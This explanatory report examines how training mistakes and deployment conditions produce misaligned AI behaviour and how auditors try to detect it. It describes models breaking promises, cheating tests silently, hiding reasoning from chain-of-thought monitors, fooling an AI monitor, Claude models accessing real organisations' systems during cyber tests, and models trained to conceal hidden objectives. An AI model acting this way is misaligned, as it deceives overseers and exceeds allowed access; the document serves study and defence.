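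Later experiments add support for the broader concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on people's satisfaction, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating. When giving shopping advice after training, the model also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague wording, and more often misled people with technically true statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes 1,221 simulated court cases in which a model playing a prosecutor tried to persuade another model playing a juror. The prosecutor was rewarded according to how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction, with a small extra reward for using the right format. Training made misaligned tactics such as inventing evidence more common, especially when the juror was hard to persuade. The reward included nothing for honesty,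 so this result is less surprising than it would be if accuracy had been rewarded.

*RLHS* (2025) examines cases where people approve of an answer because they wrongly predict its consequences. A shopper might give top marks to a confident recommendation, then find that the product lacks an essential feature when it arrives. The proposed remedy is to simulate what happens next and ask people for their rating afterwards. This resembles OpenAI's plan, after the GPT-4o update, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

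### When a model learns what is being graded

A model trained on many rewards may learn to do whatever it believes the current grader rewards, which is a more general tendency than flattery or a fondness for goblins. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

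The researchers made two copies of the model and fine-tuned them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy used the style much more often than the second, the model was following the grader. This gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small.

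They then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that it couldn't complete without that tool. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this work, a version from late in training broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but much more often when it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task. An early version showed only a small difference.

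An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune a model's weights could use this method to discover that the model follows its grader. Ordinary tests might miss this tendency, just as they might miss the evaluation-aware models that Santos-Grueiro describes. But the auditor would still need earlier versions of the model to see when the tendency developed, and the training records to work out which rewards encouraged it.

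## Can a mistake in the training procedure be found in the finished model?

OpenAI's Nerdy reward worked as designed, but favoured something its designers hadn't foreseen. A developer can also plan a sensible reward and then accidentally run a different one. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that some of their rewards had depended on a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action), which they had meant to exclude from the scoring.

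### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

A model's reasoning often contains plans that don't appear in its answer. For example, a coding model might write that it can't solve a problem and will make its program print the expected test results instead. Anyone who reads this will catch the cheating, even if the program looks normal. Developers increasingly use a second model to read the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this kind of monitoring could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

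Suppose a developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training will favour whichever gets more reward. As with flattery, training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward. In this invented case, β = 4 and the penalty subtracts 1 from the reward. Before any penalty, an honest attempt gets 0.5 on average because the problems are hard, and cheating gets 1 because it always passes the tests.

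| What the model does | Before training | After training, reasoning ungraded | After training, admitted cheating penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 60% | 17% | 64% |
| Cheats and mentions it | 36% | 75% | 5% |
| Cheats silently | 4% | 8% | 31% |

The penalty reduces cheating from 83% of attempts to 36%, but someone who relied on the model's reasoning would think it cheated only 5% of the time. Without the penalty, most of the cheating is visible in the reasoning, and the developer can fix the tests that rewarded it.

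A reward can have this effect even if it doesn't target cheating. If a grader gives slightly higher scores to reasoning that sounds careful and cooperative, the model may learn to leave out thoughts that don't sound that way.

### The errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in "environments", which include code that computes the reward for each attempt, or episode. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, reward models also received the reasoning.

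The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an earlier error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, but apparently because it had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so, rather than because it had departed from a plan.

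The same post praised OpenAI for seeming to have kept its models' reasoning out of training, and mentioned reports that staff there were working hard at it. OpenAI then disclosed errors of its own, which it had found by building a system to detect automatically when training used the reasoning and running it on records of past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines what OpenAI found. During part of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the reasoning was shown to some of the graders, which are language models whose scores helped set the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (full records of one attempt at a task).

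OpenAI therefore discovered the errors from its training records, and only afterwards investigated whether they had changed the models.

### A training run where the reasoning changed

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

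Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the longer account, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking (earning the reward in ways the developers didn't intend) became 26% more common, while words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was cheating less. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

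If we assume that the number of reward hacks grew in line with the suspicious features, these figures imply that there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, so the model learned new silent hacks faster than it gave up open ones. On this assumption, the vocabulary of cheating also shrank much faster than the number of hacks the model mentioned, perhaps because the model wrote less about each one.

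Google also did a comparison run in which the reward could not depend on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from one pair of small runs.

An inspector given only the final weights from the first run could have measured the 36.4% by giving the model tasks, but only with a way to recognise reward hacks from the solutions themselves. Similarly, the researchers who examined the hospital cost score needed a measure of health that didn't come from the label. The inspector could not have known that the figure had once been 11.2%, or that it would probably have stayed lower under a different reward. They would have found a problem, because a model that hides a third of its cheating is worrying whatever the cause, but they would not have found the training mistake behind it.

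### Looking for an effect in the released models

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

One of Anthropic's tests examined a related worry, that a model might use its reasoning text as a private code. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved the problems just as well. Paraphrasing would have broken a code that depended on exact wording. However, a thought that the model never wrote down would be missing from both the original and the paraphrase, so the test provides little evidence about omissions, which grading the reasoning encourages.

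Anthropic also argues that a model trying to hide something gains little by leaving it out of its written reasoning. Mythos Preview does much better on hard problems when it can write out its reasoning, so if a topic is absent from the text, the model probably isn't reasoning about it in many steps. This is reassuring about elaborate secret plans, but less so about simple thoughts, such as the suspicion that a task is a test.

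Interpretability tools did find unwritten thoughts of that kind. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that these tools showed Mythos Preview suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without mentioning it in its reasoning. The training error may not explain this omission, because Anthropic also cites studies of other models that often left unflattering information out of their reasoning. To find out what the error contributed, researchers would need a version of Mythos Preview trained without it. Opus 4.6 isn't a clean comparison, because Anthropic trained it with the same error.

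Comparing Mythos Preview's reasoning across tasks might help. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about Anthropic wondered whether the model controls its reasoning differently on software tasks than on the three kinds of task where the error occurred. A difference could suggest that the error affected the model, but the tasks also differ in many other ways. Finding no difference would not rule out an effect, because a habit learned in one setting can spread to others, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's goblins.

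OpenAI collected more direct evidence, described in Redwood Research's review. OpenAI compared scores from graders that received the reasoning with scores from graders that did not. The two groups disagreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. OpenAI also tracked a "monitorability score", which measures how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training.

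For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. This is the most convincing of the checks because it provides a comparison, which Mythos Preview lacks. OpenAI did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI ran experiments that put various amounts of pressure on models' reasoning, and the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the mistake had affected in any of the released models.

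Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised about deploying these models, and the disagreement is about the rest.

### An effect too rare for the tests

The reviewer's main objection is that these tests would catch a broad change in the reasoning but might miss a narrow one that matters a great deal. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to gain power, and did so in 0.1% of the trajectories that went to the affected grader. The grader lowered its score in those trajectories and ignored the reasoning in all the others. The share of all trajectories in which the reasoning changed the score would then be

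1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review misprints this as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too large.) In a training run with a million trajectories, the affected grader would score 15,000 and penalise 15 for what the model wrote about power. The model might still learn to stop writing such things.

OpenAI's comparison of graders would probably miss this. The reviewer suggests that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time. Even a 1% effect from access to the reasoning could go unnoticed among those disagreements, and the effect in the example is only 0.1%. To distinguish a disagreement rate of 3.1% from one of 3%, OpenAI would need about 230,000 comparisons of each kind, by the usual standard of two standard errors. It would take much less work to give the grader reasoning that mentions a wish for power and see whether the score falls,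 but somebody would have to think of testing for that subject.

The monitorability score would probably not detect it either, because the rest of the reasoning would be unchanged. If the model tried to do something harmful, its reasoning would probably still show the attempt. But earlier evidence that the model had a worrying goal would disappear, so developers might not learn of the goal until the model acted on it. They might also train later models on its outputs and pass the goal on.

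Whether such light pressure could change a model depends on how much training there was. The reviewer guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalised trajectories in the example would contain about 150 million of them. The reviewer argues that even this small fraction might exceed the amount of reinforcement learning in almost all published research on how quickly grading damages reasoning. But that comparison uses the misprinted figure, which is ten times too large, so the argument is weaker.

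The reviewer also assumes that pressure adds up proportionally, so that a penalty in one trajectory out of 10,000 has the same effect as training on a ten-thousandth as many trajectories with the penalty in all of them. OpenAI's experiments are evidence against a large effect on the properties they measured. However, a model might learn to leave out an occasional remark about power much faster, or much more slowly, than it learns to sound confident. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a December 2026 post from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace some of the guesswork here.

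The reviewer acknowledges that somebody at OpenAI might have noticed the remarks, which weakens the example. If 0.1% of the affected trajectories contained a remark, a person or model reading 3,000 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The trajectories would have to come from early in the affected stage, before the model learned to leave the remarks out. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

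The reviewer saw perhaps a 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed signs of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. That figure is a judgement, but the argument holds even if the chance is low. OpenAI has good evidence against a large, general effect but has published much less evidence against a narrow one. The reviewer writes that a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively would not find its case convincing at all.

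Reading GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning today would not settle the matter either, because a model that never wanted power and a model that learned not to mention wanting it would both write nothing about it. Their weights would differ, so a good enough interpretability method might distinguish them, as interpretability apparently revealed suspicions that Mythos Preview had not written down. An inspector would still have to know what to look for, and finding a hidden desire for power would not show whether a grader had taught the model not to mention it.

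### Separating the mistake from its effect

Anyone who can see from the training code and its logs exactly what text a grader received can tell whether it included the model's reasoning, even if the model learned nothing from the mistake. Any change in how revealing the model's reasoning is would be in the model itself, and may be hard to measure even for someone who knows all about the mistake.

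A mistake in training and a flaw in the finished model are only weak evidence of each other. An auditor who finds that a model leaves incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning can't conclude that a grader penalised them. The review of OpenAI's disclosure describes two other ways this can happen. The model may have inherited the habit from an earlier model's outputs, much as references to goblins got into GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Or a reward that discourages certain statements in the model's answers may lead it to stop making them in its reasoning too. The reviewer thinks it very plausible that both affect how well people can monitor OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning did.

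Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the accidents aren't the main problem for Anthropic's models either. He suspects that these models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish sharply between the space for reasoning and the space for the answer. Ordinary rewards for good answers would then shape the reasoning too. If so, Anthropic could fix every faulty environment and still see much of the same behaviour.

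A model can also inherit the effects of a mistake that never occurred in its own training. Suppose a developer fixes the error, then trains the next model partly on reasoning written by the affected one. The new model's reinforcement learning logs would contain no sign of the error, so an investigator would have to trace the fine-tuning data back to the earlier model.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. If models' reasoning is becoming less informative for many reasons at once, then seeing this change in any one model is weaker evidence of a particular mistake in its training.

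Some properties of a finished model also go unmeasured until somebody builds a test for them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Researchers who have the weights can run a new test on an old model, but they can't recover the text that a grader received during training unless the developer kept it.

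A company deciding whether to trust a model's reasoning can forgive a training mistake that did no harm, but someone deciding whether to trust the company's safety tests still has reason to care about it, because those tests depend on training having gone to plan. At Anthropic, the error affected three models before the company disclosed it. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours.

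## Which failures appear only once a model is deployed?

A model that was trained as planned and tested before release can still fail afterward because something around it changed. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the weights M stay the same while the scaffold S or the context C changes. xAI's chatbot Grok failed publicly in this way twice in 2025, and both times the company blamed the instructions the model had received.

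### Grok's instructions

Users of the social network X can tag @grok in a post, and the bot replies in public. On 14 May 2025 it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company's statement in *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), the change bypassed xAI's code review for prompts. *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to have staff monitor its answers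 around the clock.

Late on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the Grok bot added old instructions to its prompt. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", until xAI switched it off. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of how staff found the cause. They ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to check whether the behaviour changed, and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so in a thread full of hateful posts it wrote more hateful posts. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

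xAI's full statement, copied on the web page *groks instructies*, adds that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. If no other service was affected, that is good evidence that the instructions set off the posts. However, it doesn't rule out the model's training as a cause, because a model trained differently might have refused to praise Hitler even with the same three lines. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. xAI's statement reports no test of the instructions on another company's model, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

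Outsiders had trouble checking xAI's explanation. A few days before the incident, the company had also added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed this line on the day it switched the bot off. The software developer Simon Willison then noticed that one of the three lines xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts.

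An inspector with the weights, the full instructions and a few hateful threads could have run the model and seen what it wrote. That would have been more reliable than guessing from the wording of the instructions because, as one expert told CNN, a few added words sometimes have very little effect and sometimes a huge one. But the inspector could not have learned from the weights that a code update was about to add words to the instructions. xAI says it tests each new model on its own and then again inside the bot. Repeating the first test on 8 July would have given the same results as before, because the model had not changed.

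Users can also bring out such behaviour when the company has changed nothing. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 X was investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts.

### One scaffold, three models

Changing a scaffold can help one model and do nothing for another. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout on tasks that left some of the user's wishes unclear. They used four scaffolds: a plain chatbot, one that made the model clarify the request, one that made it propose a plan and ask for confirmation, and one that asked it to help the user check its answer.

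Two coders scored all 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. One score, from 0 to 2, measured "verification support", such as pointing out the assumptions and uncertainties a user would need to check.

The fourth scaffold raised Claude's score from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold. The paper calls GPT-4o "saturated", although that score is near the bottom of the scale. Llama's score varied little and was highest with the plain chatbot.

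Suppose a company builds a medical assistant on Claude with the fourth scaffold, confirms that its answers are easy to check, and then switches to GPT-4o to save money. The company could lose the scaffold's whole benefit without changing the scaffold. Standard tests probably wouldn't reveal the loss, since none of the 16 benchmarks the researchers reviewed measures whether an answer helps people check it.

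The experiment was small, with 15 transcripts for each combination of model and scaffold if they were divided evenly, so it could have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o. The coders scored what the models wrote, but listing assumptions in an answer helps only if somebody reads them.

The weights matter a great deal here, because the three models responded differently to the same scaffold. An inspector with a model's weights and the scaffold's text could run them together to see how they behave. But the inspector could not tell from the weights alone which scaffold a company uses, whether it will use the same one next month, or whether its customers read past the first line.

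### Models that act on their own results

A model's behaviour can also drift towards raising a measure without further training. An agent that acts repeatedly keeps earlier results in its prompt and can use them to do better next time. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, calls this in-context reward hacking when the loop raises harmful side effects along with the measure. *COBALT* (2026), which takes the term from 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues, stresses that the weights don't change.

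Imagine that a charity asks an agent to write its weekly email and tells it each week how many people opened the last one. The agent finds that more people open emails with alarming subject lines, so it makes each email slightly more alarming than the last, though nobody asked it to. Suppose that after n steps, 20 + 3n per cent of recipients open the email and n² per cent of those readers come away with a false belief. After two steps, 26% open it and 4% of those readers are misled. After six steps, the open rate has nearly doubled, from 20% to 38%, while the share of readers who are misled has risen from zero to 36%.

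A test that asked the model for a single email would miss this. An inspector who knew about the loop could simulate it with the weights, but would first have to estimate how the charity's supporters react to alarming subject lines, which is not a property of the model.

Experiments suggest that the length of the loop affects how often a model cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play the word game Wordle ten times in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to read the solution. Two of the models never cheated. The other three often played several games before they discovered the trick, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again in the same run, presumably in part because the trick was now in its memory. Cheating was much more common by the tenth game than in the first, so a test of only one game would have understated it.

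*COBALT* reports that even recent models, when given feedback from faulty tests, wrote a considerable number of programs that exploited that feedback. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how such strategies pass from one agent to another. When they do, an agent's behaviour may depend on what other agents wrote before it.

Sometimes the loop runs through people's lives instead of the model's prompt. Performative prediction is prediction that alters what it predicts. For example, a lender may charge higher interest to borrowers who it thinks will default, and the higher payments may then cause more of them to default. Suppose that for one group of borrowers

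actual default rate = 5% + ½ × predicted default rate.

The lender first predicts that 6% of borrowers will default, but 8% do. It retrains its model on the new records and predicts 8%, but 9% default. After retraining again, it predicts 9%, and 9.5% default. The predictions approach 10%, where exactly 10% of borrowers default and the model looks perfect. Yet half of those defaults would not have happened if the lender had ignored the prediction and charged everyone the lower interest rate.

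Unlike the charity's agent, this model changes each time the lender retrains it, but the final weights still don't show the problem. An inspector could read the 10% prediction from the model and confirm it from the lender's records. To discover the 5%, somebody would have to vary the interest rate, preferably at random, and see how many people default. The hypothetical intensive care model had the same flaw, because its pessimistic predictions discouraged a treatment and so came true.

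### A test with a live internet connection

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, in which they had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an environment built by an outside partner had left the internet accessible.

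These were tests, but a model with working tools can do the same damage in a test as in a product in public use. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards it adds to released models, as is normal for such tests.

When the company first described three of the incidents on 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. In a later, longer assessment, it backed away from this view and said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

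Anthropic now divides the responsibility between the environment and the model. The configuration error was the "proximate cause", and the company believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. But the error also exposed a failure in the models, which behaved badly once they had the connection. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed this. The company thinks a model should act appropriately even when other protections fail.

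The evidence against the model is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result from the incident, in isolation, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly identified a sign of the real internet. So Mythos 5 could identify the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

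They also re-ran the model from chosen points in the record after editing what it could see. At one of these points, when given stronger evidence that the system was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in its reasoning in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with either level of evidence. It stopped taking that route only when a line explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those runs.

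If the model had acted only because it thought everything was fake, its behaviour should have changed when its stated view did. These results are therefore hard to reconcile with Anthropic's first explanation, but they don't establish that the model secretly knew the truth. Interpretability tools gave only weak hints of unstated doubts, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

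How much the environment and the model each contributed differs between incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added a forceful note that access was prohibited, it stopped completely. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it could no longer reach its target, but the command for giving up failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried seven more times. An internal research model also lost its target partway through. When researchers re-ran it from that point with a clear way to stop without penalty, it stopped within four turns every time. Better-designed tests might have prevented much of the trouble with these models without any change to their weights.

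Anthropic's re-runs show that an inspector with the weights and the right context could replay the record, change one detail at a time and estimate how often the model would go ahead. But nobody had that context before the incidents, because Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. An inspector also cannot learn from the weights whether the test environment is connected to a practice network or to a real business.

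Recreating the situation afterwards also has limits. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. It was right, because the situation was simulated, so these percentages may not predict what the newer models would do on the real internet.

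### Finding failures in live use

Anthropic found the incidents by searching records of what its models had done. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which the model had internet access. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

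Anthropic ran one of its existing AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

This kind of search works when investigators know what they are looking for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to find failures that nobody has thought of, starting from users' reactions. AI judges read ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, looking for signs that a user's mood is getting worse. They then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group the problems they find by theme.

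Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. Some of the failures would have been very hard to find without the user's reply. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and it was unclear whether this meant some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. Another user might have wanted that code. In a different conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, which would have been harmless if made only once.

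As a check, the judges compared conversations with different models and found differences OpenAI already knew about, such as that GPT-5 had a cooler tone and made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. This result is reassuring, but it only tests the judges on known failures, and Sheahan does not say how many failures were new to OpenAI. More capable judges were better at spotting real problems without raising false alarms, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1.

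OpenAI measured this on a collection with a higher share of problems than ordinary use has, and a judge's flags are less reliable when problems are rarer. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If half the conversations contain violations, about 95% of its flags are right. If only 2% do, about 27% are right, and someone has to sort through the false ones.

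The method also depends on users being unhappy. The flattering GPT-4o update seemed to please the people who tried it before launch, so a search for worsening moods might have missed much of the problem. The person harmed may also not be in the conversation. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, in what may have been a romance scam. The judges noticed only because the user's draft messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". ChatGPT's records would not have shown whether the recipient lost money.

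## How much can interpretability reveal about these failures?

Interpretability has had mixed results in the cases so far. It showed that Claude Mythos Preview often internally represented its situation as a possible test when its written output didn't mention this. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a probe could barely separate correct programs from wrong ones. To measure the tools more systematically, researchers run auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

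### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised a game in which four teams searched for a hidden objective in a language model. The model exploited supposed biases of reward models and concealed that it did so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced this model using a public Llama model. They first trained Llama on invented documents about 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit these biases, and finally to avoid admitting this under questioning. They left five biases out of the second stage, but the model exploited those too, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

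Three of the four original teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues point out that these three had access to the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show how much a team could have found by inspecting the weights without the data.

Later work suggests that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning the game. Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with AI agents that could start afresh many times. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fix on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to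 42%. These percentages may be too favourable, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agents.

Even the interpretability tools depended on the training data. The sparse autoencoder in the original game had learned its dictionary partly from the planted documents. Those documents describe the biases outright, so an auditor who finds one has largely found the answer. Real training data rarely contain descriptions of their own flaws, and OpenAI, for example, had no document stating that its Nerdy reward favoured goblins.

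Using a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted fictional documents, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films, encouraged people to vote or put a country's population in brackets. The feature was also active on the planted documents, which is good evidence that the model had linked these habits to the documents' content about reward models. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew which habits to compare it with, and they say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

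### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One game with one model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only the work of Anthropic's researchers. They trained the model to show each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to the behaviour, which gave four versions of each.

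An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one further tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
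| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words the helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods. They work by moving the model out of the question-and-answer format in which it learned to hide its behaviour. For example, when a model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's side of a conversation, it generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from other companies.

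White-box tools improved audits of some models and worsened audits of others. When researchers had used documents to train the behaviour into a model and applied the weaker training against admitting it, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference when models had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and received the same weaker training. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on demonstrations. Nobody knows which of these methods best imitates a fault that arises by accident, so the 6.7-point gain may not carry over to real audits.

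Some cases show why more information can lower the success rate. One model was sceptical of proposed AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about policy, and it then succeeded 8 times. With a black-box tool, it succeeded 15 times. Another model wrote programs that only printed the expected test results, and the autoencoder listed features for programming-contest problems. This was a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

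The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool may produce the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right conclusion. The gap may narrow with more capable investigators, so the results are better evidence of how well one fairly small model used the information in the activations than of how much information they contain.

### Clinical biases and lies

A model with a demographic bias resembles the failures in hospitals more closely than one with a secret political loyalty does. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to use shortcuts on multiple-choice medical questions. Some versions favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and some favoured low doses for Asian patients. Training included only the biased answers and no reasoning,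 so any reasoning the model later wrote came from the original Llama.

An AI auditor examined 163 of these models, starting from ten answers affected by the bias. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools improved its reports on models with a racial bias. On models with an age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary questioning worked best on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias, and an auditor has little need to inspect the internals of those models.

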